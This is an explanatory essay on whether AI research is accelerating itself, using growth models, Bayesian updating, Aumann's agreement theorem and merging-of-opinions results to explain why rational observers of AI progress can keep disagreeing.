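# Why rational observers may keep disagreeing about whether AI research is accelerating itself

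## What observers of AI progress disagree about, and how evidence should move them

AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas for the next generation of systems. Observers who read the same published figures disagree about how this has affected the pace of progress. Some think AI research has begun to speed itself up, while others think more chips, staff and data are enough to explain the fast progress.

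*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that AI could accelerate its own development to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, but people use the term loosely. Two researchers sorted its uses in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some writers count any feedback from AI systems to their successors. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others require the whole process to run without people. Two observers can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started.

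### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence "AI is accelerating AI research" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The *speed-up claim* is that AI capabilities are now improving faster than they did in a stated earlier period. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete on its own, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that the time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend. Anyone who accepts the measure and both trends accepts the speed-up claim, whatever they think is causing the speed-up.

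The *attribution claim* is that the speed-up comes from AI doing AI research, and not from more computing power, staff or data. Many speed-ups would have other causes. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable fraction of computing budgets. On that account, the speed-up was real, but it came from companies moving computing power into a kind of training that had received little of it, which would have worked with human researchers alone.

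*Self-sustaining feedback* means that each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner even with no growth in other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" in nearly the same way. The claim that AI progress has this feedback is harder to check than the other two because it is about what would happen if staff, chips and data stopped growing, which nobody has observed.

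The first two claims can be true while the third is false. Cunningham and colleagues take roughly this position. They consider AI's contribution to AI progress meaningful, but their rough calibration puts the feedback below the self-sustaining threshold, though rising. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a growing share of AI in research does not demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating each other's work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses these cases to argue that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work than the last. Someone who sees only the dates of the improvements would miss this increase in work.

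### When feedback sustains itself

A small model turns the third claim into a condition on one number. Let A stand for software efficiency, so that when A doubles, developers can reach the same performance with half the computing. Suppose A grows according to

growth rate of A = constant × (AI research effort)^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the easy improvements run out, so the larger β is, the more past progress slows future progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced this law in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies it to software.

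Now let AI systems do the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to A. Putting A in place of effort gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates without added outside input. If λ is smaller, growth slows. The condition for self-sustaining feedback is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the ratio economists call the returns to research effort. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, at a constant rate.

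Each doubling of A multiplies the time needed for the next doubling by 2^(β − λ). In an example where β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, λ = 1.2 makes each doubling take 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next three take 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months. Under the equation, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years, so some physical limit must stop it from holding before then. With λ = 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, so the next three take 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months. If experiments also need chips and the stock of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers have to wait for the same chips and each adds less, which lowers r and can push it below 1.

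Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a version of the model without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

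The ratio r determines whether successive doublings get faster or slower, but not by how much. In Forethought's example with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 23% in the case above. The two cases have the same r but different exponents, because Forethought's formula in effect sets λ to 1, so that β alone determines r. The ratio can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one component of the work until that component reaches a ceiling or one that AI cannot help with becomes the bottleneck. For example, code that already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed can at most double in speed.

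The model also shows how the first two claims can hold without the third. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 12 months. AI systems then arrive that double total research effort, and staff and chips stay fixed afterwards. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the doubling time falls at once to 7.4 months, entirely because of AI. But it rises to 9.1 months after one more doubling of A, 11.2 after two and 13.8 after three, which is longer than before the AI systems arrived. With λ = 1.2, the doubling time falls to 5.2 months, then to 4.5 and 4.0. In both cases AI causes a large speed-up in the first months. The cases differ only in whether progress then slows or keeps accelerating, and in practice growing budgets for staff and chips would blur that difference.

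### Bayes' rule in odds form

People already have opinions when they see such evidence. A *prior* is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Here the hypothesis is self-sustaining feedback. We call people who give it a high prior *strong-feedback observers* and people who give it a low prior *weak-feedback observers*.

Bayes' rule states how a prior should change. The probability of hypothesis H after evidence E equals the prior probability of H, times the probability of E if H is true, divided by the overall probability of E. The same formula holds for the hypothesis that H is false. Dividing the first by the second removes the overall probability of E, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, and leaves

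odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence should not change anyone's odds, however striking it looks.

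Two hypothetical observers have different priors that feedback in AI research is self-sustaining, one of 50% and the other of 2%. Three laboratories independently run the same test. Each holds its staff and computing power constant for a while and checks whether comparable improvements arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Both observers think a positive report has a 50% chance if feedback is self-sustaining and a 10% chance, through luck or sloppy measurement, if it is not, so they agree that each positive report has a likelihood ratio of 5. All three reports come back positive.

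| Positive reports | Strong-feedback observer | Weak-feedback observer | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (1 to 1) | 2% (1 to 49) | 48 | 3.89 |
| 1 | 83% (5 to 1) | 9% (5 to 49) | 74 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 96% (25 to 1) | 34% (25 to 49) | 62 | 3.89 |
| 3 | 99% (125 to 1) | 72% (125 to 49) | 27 | 3.89 |

After the first report, both observers multiply their odds by 5, but the gap between them in percentage points widens. The same multiplication adds 33 points for someone who starts at 50% and only 7 points for someone who starts at 2%. A bystander might conclude that the evidence had polarised them, even though both moved in the same direction. Later, the strong-feedback observer's probability nears 100% and can rise little further, and the other observer catches up.

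The pattern is easier to see with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each report adds the logarithm of 5, about 1.61, to both observers' log-odds. The *log-odds gap*, the distance between their beliefs on this scale, therefore stays at the logarithm of 49, about 3.89, which their priors set. Since 3.89 divided by 1.61 is 2.4, the weak-feedback observer is always about 2.4 reports behind. A fourth positive report would take the pair to 99.8% and 93%, and few practical decisions would depend on that difference.

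Under Bayes' rule, anyone who would raise their estimate after a positive report has to lower it after a negative one, so they can't treat faster progress as confirmation and slower progress as neutral. On the numbers above, a negative result has a 50% chance if feedback is self-sustaining and a 90% chance otherwise. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.56, which would lower the strong-feedback observer's estimate from 50% to 36%.

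Two conditions in this example are easy to overlook when the evidence is real, and the first is that the pieces of evidence are independent. On 5 November 2026, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A day later, Lorica (2026) gave much the same figure in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Both were describing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A reader who saw all three had one piece of evidence, and if its likelihood ratio was 5, they should multiply their odds by 5. Treating the three as independent would multiply the odds by 125, which would move the weak-feedback observer from 2% to 72% because of a single study.

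The other condition is that observers use the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis under discussion. A finding that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before is strong evidence for the speed-up claim, but it may be weak evidence for self-sustaining feedback. Suppose an observer thinks such a finding has a 90% chance if feedback is self-sustaining and a 60% chance if it is not, because AI assistance could produce a one-time jump anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 50% credence to 60% and a 2% credence to 3%. In much of the public argument about acceleration, one side offers strong evidence for the speed-up claim, and the other correctly replies that it is weak evidence for self-sustaining feedback.

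### Three sources of lasting disagreement

The two observers above differ only in their priors. Priors on this subject differ partly because people start from different comparison cases. Someone who starts from the economy as a whole has reason to begin low, because Erdil and colleagues estimate r at about 0.25 for US productivity, although they also find only a weak link in the data between research spending and results. Their central estimates for software are higher, at about 0.8 for a chess engine and 1.4 for computer vision. For computer vision, they began with a deliberately vague prior, whose 90% range for r ran from about 0.03 to 37, and a single data point on the speed of progress narrowed that range to between 0.8 and 2.4. The narrower range still includes the cutoff of 1, and they warn that with so little data the results depend on exactly how one specifies the prior.

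The conclusions people draw from this kind of evidence are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats self-accelerating software growth as plausible and the evidence for it as inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) judges that preliminary evidence suggests a software-driven explosion is possible. Someone who puts the probability of self-acceleration at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% could accept both statements. But if they differ only in their priors, more shared evidence of the same quality brings their probabilities closer together, as in the table. Theorems on the merging of opinions give the general conditions for this.

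A second source of disagreement is how people interpret the evidence. A *signal model* is a person's set of beliefs about how the observed data would arise if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Likelihood ratios come from signal models, so people with different signal models will get different ratios from the same data. For example, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and ignore quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, ran the figure through standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree. All of them are working from the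 same figure and differ over what would have produced it.

Staff surveys have caused a similar disagreement. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its employees used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results gave "little evidence" about the overall level of risk. In Bayesian terms, this amounts to a likelihood ratio close to 1.

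Unlike a difference in priors, a difference of this kind can grow as evidence accumulates. Suppose the weak-feedback observer suspects that laboratories report accelerating progress almost regardless of the truth, so that each positive report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. After three reports, the strong-feedback observer is at 99%, as before, while the weak-feedback observer has gone from 2% to only 3.4%. The log-odds gap between them has grown from 3.9 to 8.2, and every further report of the same sort will widen it, even though both are applying Bayes' rule correctly. Evidence about the reports themselves might help, such as how often laboratories with no real acceleration have claimed it.

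The remaining source of disagreement is private information. Two people can share a prior and a signal model and still disagree because one has seen more evidence. If both start at 20% and one reads an internal document with a likelihood ratio of 10, that person moves to 71% while the other stays at 20%. In principle, sharing the document would end the disagreement immediately.

In practice, the owner of the document may refuse to share it. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, but outsiders got less. METR disclosed in its companion assessment that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. The public can read METR's conclusions but must largely trust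 the evidence and reasoning behind them, so how far readers should move depends on what they think of METR's judgment as well as its data. Publishing the redacted material might not end the disagreement either. METR reports that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remain significantly uncertain about it, so some apparent differences in information could turn out to be differences in signal models.

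## Aumann's agreement theorem and why it does not force agreement here

Private information looks like the easiest source of disagreement to remove, because people can share it. According to Aumann's agreement theorem, people who start from the same prior can agree without sharing their evidence. They only need to tell each other their probabilities, provided each can work out what the other's number implies. This seems to rule out two reasonable people knowing each other's forecasts about AI and still disagreeing.

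### The theorem and its proof

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability a person gives the event after considering their evidence. This holds even if the two people have seen entirely different evidence.

A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If the two trust each other and tell each other their posteriors face to face, the posteriors become common knowledge.

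Aumann defined common knowledge precisely using *information partitions*. A state is one way the world might be. Each person's evidence divides the states into groups, and the person can tell which group contains the true state but not which state in that group is true. Starting from the true state, one can move to any state that either person's evidence groups with it, then repeat the process from there any number of times. An event is common knowledge if it includes every state reachable this way.

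Aumann's example has four equally likely states. In the version below, the two people are Ada and Ben, and the event is an AI takeoff, a period in which self-sustaining feedback makes AI progress much faster. The true state is state 1.

| State | Takeoff? | Ada's group | Ada's probability | Ben's group | Ben's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
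| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Ada's probability is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each knows the other's number, because Ben's is 1/3 in both of the states Ada considers possible and Ada's is 1/2 in every state. They can still disagree because Ben's number is not common knowledge. Ben cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Ada could not rule out state 4, where Ben would be certain of a takeoff. So Ben does not know that Ada knows his number.

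The proof is short. It starts with the smallest event that is common knowledge between Ada and Ben. No step within either person's groups leads out of this event, so it consists of whole groups of Ada's and also of whole groups of Ben's. If Ada's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value q in each of her groups inside the event. Her prior probability of a takeoff given the whole event is an average of these values, so it is also q. Likewise, if Ben's posterior is common knowledge, it equals his prior probability of a takeoff given the event. If they share a prior, these two probabilities are the same, so their posteriors are equal.

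Aumann's proof uses the shared prior only in its last step. If Ada and Ben have different priors, the earlier steps still hold, so each one's posterior equals their own prior conditioned on the facts that are common knowledge between them. Any difference that remains once their posteriors are common knowledge therefore comes from their priors.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

In the example, Ada and Ben can reach agreement by announcing their probabilities in turn. Ada says 1/2. Ben learns nothing from this, because she would say it in every state. Ben says 1/3, which rules out state 4. Ada still cannot tell state 1 from state 2, so she says 1/2 again. This time Ben learns something, because in state 3 she would now know that no takeoff was coming and would say 0. He rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2.

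Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall their 1982 proof that when two rational people with a common prior keep telling each other their probabilities, and there are finitely many states, the exchange always ends in agreement. The two may repeat the same two different numbers for any finite number of rounds and then suddenly agree. The 2023 paper proves that any finite sequence of stated probabilities could come from two such people, unless one claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree.

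Two people can also agree without using all the evidence they have between them. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and Ada sees one while Ben sees the other. Each puts the probability that the coins match at 1/2, whatever they see, so they agree at once, although showing each other their coins would settle the question.

Aaronson found in *The Complexity of Agreement* that the length of the exchange does not explain why real people fail to agree, though he had suspected it did. Suppose two people will tolerate a gap of at most ε between their estimates, and a chance of at most δ, as judged by their shared prior, of ending up further apart than that. They need at most 1/(δε²) messages. That is at most 1,000 messages to agree within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, and at most 64 to agree within 25 points with 75% probability. The limit is the same however much evidence each person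 holds.

The proof tracks the average square of each person's estimate across all the states. This average rises as a person learns more, because better-informed estimates spread out towards 0 and 1. As long as the probability that the two estimates differ by more than ε is greater than δ, each message raises the larger of the two averages by more than δε². Neither average can exceed 1, so the process must stop within 1/(δε²) messages. Messages amounting to "high", "medium" or "low" also work in place of exact numbers, though the limit Aaronson proved for them is about 3,000 times larger.

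Calculating each message is a bigger obstacle. Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes a number of steps exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is far too many to be practical. He expects later work to improve on it, and concludes that the main explanation for lasting disagreement must lie in people's priors.

### Whether rational people share a prior

Economists call the theorem's first premise the common prior assumption. Aumann credits the economist John Harsanyi with the strongest case for it, which is that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If Harsanyi is right, a strong-feedback observer and a weak-feedback observer who have always had the same information cannot both be rational.

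Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both from the same behaviour. Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against the assumption, because the theorem implies that people with common priors could not publicly disagree about anything. People who seem rational do this all the time, so a theory that rules it out will miss important features of the world.

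Some economists reply that without common priors they could explain any behaviour by picking suitable priors. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, answers that they already accept the same freedom when they let tastes differ. Hédoin also finds Aumann's later defence of the assumption circular. Aumann showed that people have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and if those with the same information always assign the same probabilities, but the second condition is more or less the assumption itself.

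Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a different defence, based on where priors come from. Hanson imagines that each person has a *pre-prior*, a set of beliefs about which priors people would end up with and how those priors relate to the facts. A person's prior should then be what their pre-prior would give once they learned who had received which prior. In symbols, if q is person i's pre-prior and p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone received,

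q(event | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(event)

Suppose Ada's prior for self-sustaining feedback is 50% and Ben's is 2%. Ada thinks that accidents of upbringing and career gave them these priors, and that the accidents could as easily have gone the other way, whatever the truth about AI. She therefore learns nothing about AI from who got which prior, so her pre-prior must give feedback the same probability in the actual case and in the swapped case. But Hanson's condition requires 50% in the actual case and 2% in the swapped one. To meet this condition, she must believe that she would have had a high prior only in situations where feedback really was more likely, and that Ben's prior adds no information about AI to hers.

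Hanson's example is two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite. They cannot both attribute their disagreement to ordinary genetic inheritance, because whether a sibling inherits optimism or pessimism does not depend on the size of the universe.

Hanson does not assume that people share a pre-prior, so Ada and Ben could each meet the condition by believing that their own background tracks the truth better than the other's. Ada might say that years in an AI laboratory taught her what feedback looks like, and Ben might say that years of studying economic growth taught him how rare explosive growth is. Hanson would count these lessons as information, which Ada and Ben could exchange. They would then differ only in the leanings they had before their training, and it is hard to see why either leaning would have tracked the truth about AI.

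Aaronson accepts that priors have arbitrary origins but denies that people must therefore give theirs up. Ada can work out what she would believe with Ben's prior without adopting it. It is also unclear what would determine the one correct prior. One proposal gives more weight to possibilities that a short computer program can generate, but the weights then depend on the choice of programming language. Still, Aaronson does not conclude that all priors are equally rational.

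Hanson's argument applies to someone who admits that they would hold the opposite view if they had happened to enter a different field. Unless they have some reason to think their choice of field made them more likely to be right, they should hold their prior less firmly. The argument does not show which prior is right, or that the two sides should meet halfway.

### Stating conclusions without reasons

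The second premise, common knowledge, is demanding, and this matters when people publish a number without the evidence behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Ada and Ben both start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin in private. Ada then gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3, and Ben gives it 1/3. If both know that each had exactly one toss, they can infer that one toss was heads and the other tails, and both move to 1/2.

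But Ada would also have reached 2/3 after three heads in four tosses, and Ben would also have reached 1/3 after one head in four, so their first numbers do not show how much evidence each has. If Ada had one toss and Ben had four, their pooled evidence is two heads in five tosses, and the right probability is 3/7, or 43%. If Ada had four and Ben had one, it is three heads in five, and the right probability is 4/7, or 57%. Further rounds would still bring them to agreement, because each revision gives a clue to the number of tosses. But they can read these clues only because they share a prior about how many tosses each might have had.

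A listener can learn from someone's estimate only by knowing what that person would have said in other circumstances. Aaronson notes that if people do not know each other's information partitions, messages between them are useless. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies several further conditions that Aumann's proof needs, such as common knowledge of which prior the two people share and that each updates on it by Bayes' rule. Lederman constructs cases in which two people share a prior, update correctly and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but still disagree because one of these conditions fails.

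Forecasters of AI progress rarely meet these conditions. Someone who has seen redacted company evidence may be allowed to publish a probability but not the reasons for it. Others rely on impressions, formed over years of work, that they could not fully put into words. A reader who sees only "60%" cannot tell whether the forecaster has new information or started with a high prior.

### Whether lasting disagreement is dishonest

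The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have argued that most real disagreement is not honest. They mainly mean that people give their own reasoning more credit than that of people who disagree with them, while criticising others for doing the same, rather than that people lie. This kind of self-flattery is common, and Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleagues.

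Lederman argues that if lasting disagreement is irrational, it is unclear who would count as rational. Some scientists have argued with one another in person and in print for decades, and some jurors still differ after sincerely debating a long trial. These are about the best efforts people can make to weigh evidence. After working on the problem, Aaronson preferred the explanation that honest people keep disagreeing because they have different priors. Before then, one tempting explanation had been that someone in any persistent dispute must be dishonest, irrational or indifferent to the truth.

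*Rational Dialogues* shows that if two forecasters never claim certainty, no finite record of their published probabilities can prove that either was irrational, because some set of private evidence would make the whole exchange reasonable. An outside observer who accuses a forecaster of dishonesty therefore needs other evidence, such as the forecaster demanding far better data from opponents than from allies.

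### Two forecasters of an AI takeoff

Suppose Ada publishes a 60% probability of an AI takeoff by a certain date and Ben publishes 5%. When they read each other's forecasts, how much each should change their own depends on what they think the other's is based on.

First suppose they share a prior of 20%, each has independent private evidence, and both know this. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and Ada's 60% is odds of 3 to 2, so her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 6. Ben's 5% is odds of 1 to 19, so his evidence had a ratio of 4/19, or about 0.21. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives odds of 6 to 19, or 24%. Ada should lower her estimate from 60% to 24% and Ben should raise his from 5% to 24%, without either of them revealing any evidence.

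Now suppose Ada and Ben have seen only the same public evidence, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, but have different priors. Ben can then learn about Ada's prior from her estimate, but nothing new about AI. Unless they accept Hanson's argument for trusting their own priors less, neither should change their estimate.

In practice, Ben will be unsure which of these cases he is in. Say he thinks it equally likely that Ada has private evidence and that she merely has a high prior. If she has private evidence, he thinks she had a 30% chance of publishing 60% if a takeoff is coming and a 5% chance if it is not, the same ratio of 6. If she merely has a high prior, she would have published 60% either way. Averaging the two cases, the chance that she would publish 60% is 65% if a takeoff is coming and 52.5% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.24. Ben should therefore move from 5% to about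 6%. If Ada reasons about Ben in the same way, with chances of 4% and 19% instead of 30% and 5%, she should move from 60% to about 57%.

So learning the other's number should usually move each of them a little, and much more if they have good reason to think the other knows something they don't. Ben would learn more from finding out why Ada says 60% than from hearing the number again.

Of the theorem's premises, the common prior most clearly fails for such forecasters. In Aumann's framework, a prior includes a person's signal model as well as their opening probability for a takeoff, so people with different signal models have different priors even if they start at the same percentage. Common knowledge usually fails too, but Ada and Ben could help fix that by talking at length and showing each other their evidence. Their disagreement can last even if both are honest and rational.

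Ada can check whether she is treating Ben as someone who shares her prior by predicting his next estimate. Aaronson shows that if she hears Ben's 5%, considers it and still answers 60%, she should expect his next estimate to be 60% on average, though it might be higher or lower. If she expects it to stay near 5%, she already thinks that Ben has a different prior or is not reasoning well.

A bet would be another check. Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if a takeoff happens. Ada values it at 60 cents and would buy it from Ben, who values it at 5 cents. If they had a common prior, each would take the other's willingness to trade as a sign that the other knows something. As Hédoin explains, they should then revise their estimates until neither wants to trade. If Ada and Ben have shared all their evidence and both still want the bet, more discussion is unlikely to bring them to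 agreement, though new observations might.

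## When shared data make opinions merge

People who still disagree after discussion may come to agree as they observe new data. Aumann's theorem covers people with the same prior and different evidence. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied the opposite case, in which people with different priors see the same data. They proved that under one condition these people's forecasts become close and stay close. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarizes the result as agreement among all rational people who are "not too opinionated", though the exact condition is stricter than that phrase suggests.

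### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Ada and Ben watch an endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, which might be coin tosses or quarterly scores of AI systems. Ada's probabilities for everything the sequence might do make up a measure P, and Ben's make up a measure Q. Both update by Bayes' rule. After n observations, the distance between their forecasts is

dₙ = the largest gap |P(D | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(D | x₁, …, xₙ)| over all future events D

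The events D include next quarter's score and facts about the whole future, such as whether scores ever stop rising. If dₙ is 0.05, the probabilities Ada and Ben assign to any of these events differ by at most 5 percentage points.

Ben's measure is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Ada's, written Q ≪ P, if every event that has probability zero for Ada also has probability zero for Ben. The theorem is then

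if Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability 1

If Ada rules out nothing that Ben considers possible, Ben should be certain that their forecasts will merge. If Ben also rules out nothing that Ada considers possible, both should be certain of it. Their forecasts can start far apart. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that probabilities of 99% and 1% for the same event are compatible with absolute continuity, while one in a million and zero are not.

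Suppose Ada is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Ben is certain that it is fair. The condition fails because Ada gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being 60%, while Ben gives it probability 0. After a million tosses, Ada will still expect 60% heads and Ben 50%. In an example from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, neither observer is certain of the coin's bias. A sceptic starts out expecting heads on 11% of tosses and an optimist on 89%, but both give some probability to every range of possible biases. The condition then holds in both directions, and their forecasts merge.

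The statistician Leonard Savage noticed that the condition is easier to check when the observations are independent draws from a process with an unknown parameter. Absolute continuity then holds for the forecasts exactly when it holds for the priors on that parameter, so it is enough to compare which parameter values each person rules out.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, prove the theorem using imagined bets. In the earlier example where Ada is certain that the chance of heads is 60% and Ben is certain that it is 50%, suppose Ben pays Ada $9 for each heads and Ada pays Ben $11 for each tails. Ada expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1 per toss, and Ben expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that their own average gain will approach $1 per toss and considers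 it impossible that the other's will.

The same argument works for any lasting disagreement. If Ada's and Ben's probabilities keep differing by more than some fixed amount ε, they can make an endless series of such bets, each ending before the next begins, with no payment above 2/ε. Their disagreement about probabilities can therefore last only if they also disagree about what is possible.

Blackwell and Dubins cautioned that the theorem is about forecasts people make after seeing the data. So Ada's and Ben's present forecasts need not be any closer for 2040 than for 2027.

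An old complaint against treating probability as personal opinion is that scientific conclusions seem to be a matter of taste if everyone may start from their own prior. Such results offered an answer. Savage and the psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman replied in 1963 that people call empirical research objective partly because divergent opinions merge. The philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment will "swamp divergent prior distributions". On this view, strong-feedback and weak-feedback observers will come to agree if they keep watching.

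### Probability zero and one in a million

A *dogmatic prior* gives probability zero to something that may be true. No evidence can raise that probability, because multiplying odds of zero by any likelihood ratio still gives zero.

Whether feedback is self-sustaining depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above or below 1. A weak-feedback observer is dogmatic if their prior puts all its probability below 1, and a strong-feedback observer is dogmatic if theirs puts it all above 1. Suppose for simplicity that r can only be 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 or 1.6, and that ten independent measurements of r average 1.2, each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.4. Three observers update on these measurements as follows.

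| Value of r | Weak-feedback, dogmatic | Weak-feedback, confident | Strong-feedback, dogmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% → 0% | 60% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% → 100% | 38% → 15% | 0% → 0% |
| 1.2 | 0% → 0% | 1.5% → 85% | 50% → 99% |
| 1.6 | 0% → 0% | 0.5% → 0.2% | 50% → 0.7% |

The two weak-feedback observers start with nearly the same probability that r is above 1, 0% and 2%, and finish at 0% and 85%. The dogmatic one, who stays at 0%, still moves from a best guess of 0.4 to near-certainty that r is 0.8, and might sincerely claim to have followed the data. If the measurements had averaged 0.8 instead, the dogmatic strong-feedback observer would have become almost certain that r was 1.2. So revising an estimate of r does not show that someone is open to the other side's view.

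The theorem applies to any positive prior, even one in a million, but in practice a prior that small can be almost as hard to move as zero. Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Going from 2% (odds of 1 to 49) to even odds takes log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits, while going from one in a million to even odds takes about 20. The number of independent findings needed depends on how strong each one is.

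| Likelihood ratio of each finding | Bits per finding | Findings needed from 2% | Findings needed from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 10 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 22 | 76 |

Nine strong, independent tests of AI research would be hard to find, because few companies can run them. If one flaw could affect all the tests, even more than nine might not be enough.

### Agreeing on the data but not the mechanism

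People can come to agree in their forecasts of observations and still disagree about the causes. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who hears the results of endless tosses of a coin and has to work out whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination. Two people who start with different opinions about the denomination will therefore keep them, even as their forecasts of future tosses come to agree. Statisticians call a hypothesis that such data cannot settle *nonidentifiable*.

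Self-sustaining feedback may be partly like this, because it is defined by what would happen if staff, chips and data stopped growing. Suppose Ada and Ben both think there is a 1% chance that these inputs stop growing next year. Ada thinks progress would then have a 90% chance of continuing to accelerate, while Ben thinks the chance would be 10%. Ada's probability that inputs stop growing and progress still accelerates is therefore 0.9%, and Ben's is 0.1%. If they agree about everything else, their forecasts of any event differ by at most 0.8 percentage points, even though they are 80 points apart on whether the feedback is self-sustaining. If the inputs never stop growing, the theorem does not require that gap to close.

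The attribution claim has the same problem. Ada may credit AI researchers for a rise in capabilities, while Ben may credit larger chip budgets. As long as both inputs grow together and both explanations predict the same scores, each new score has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about who is right.

### No date for agreement

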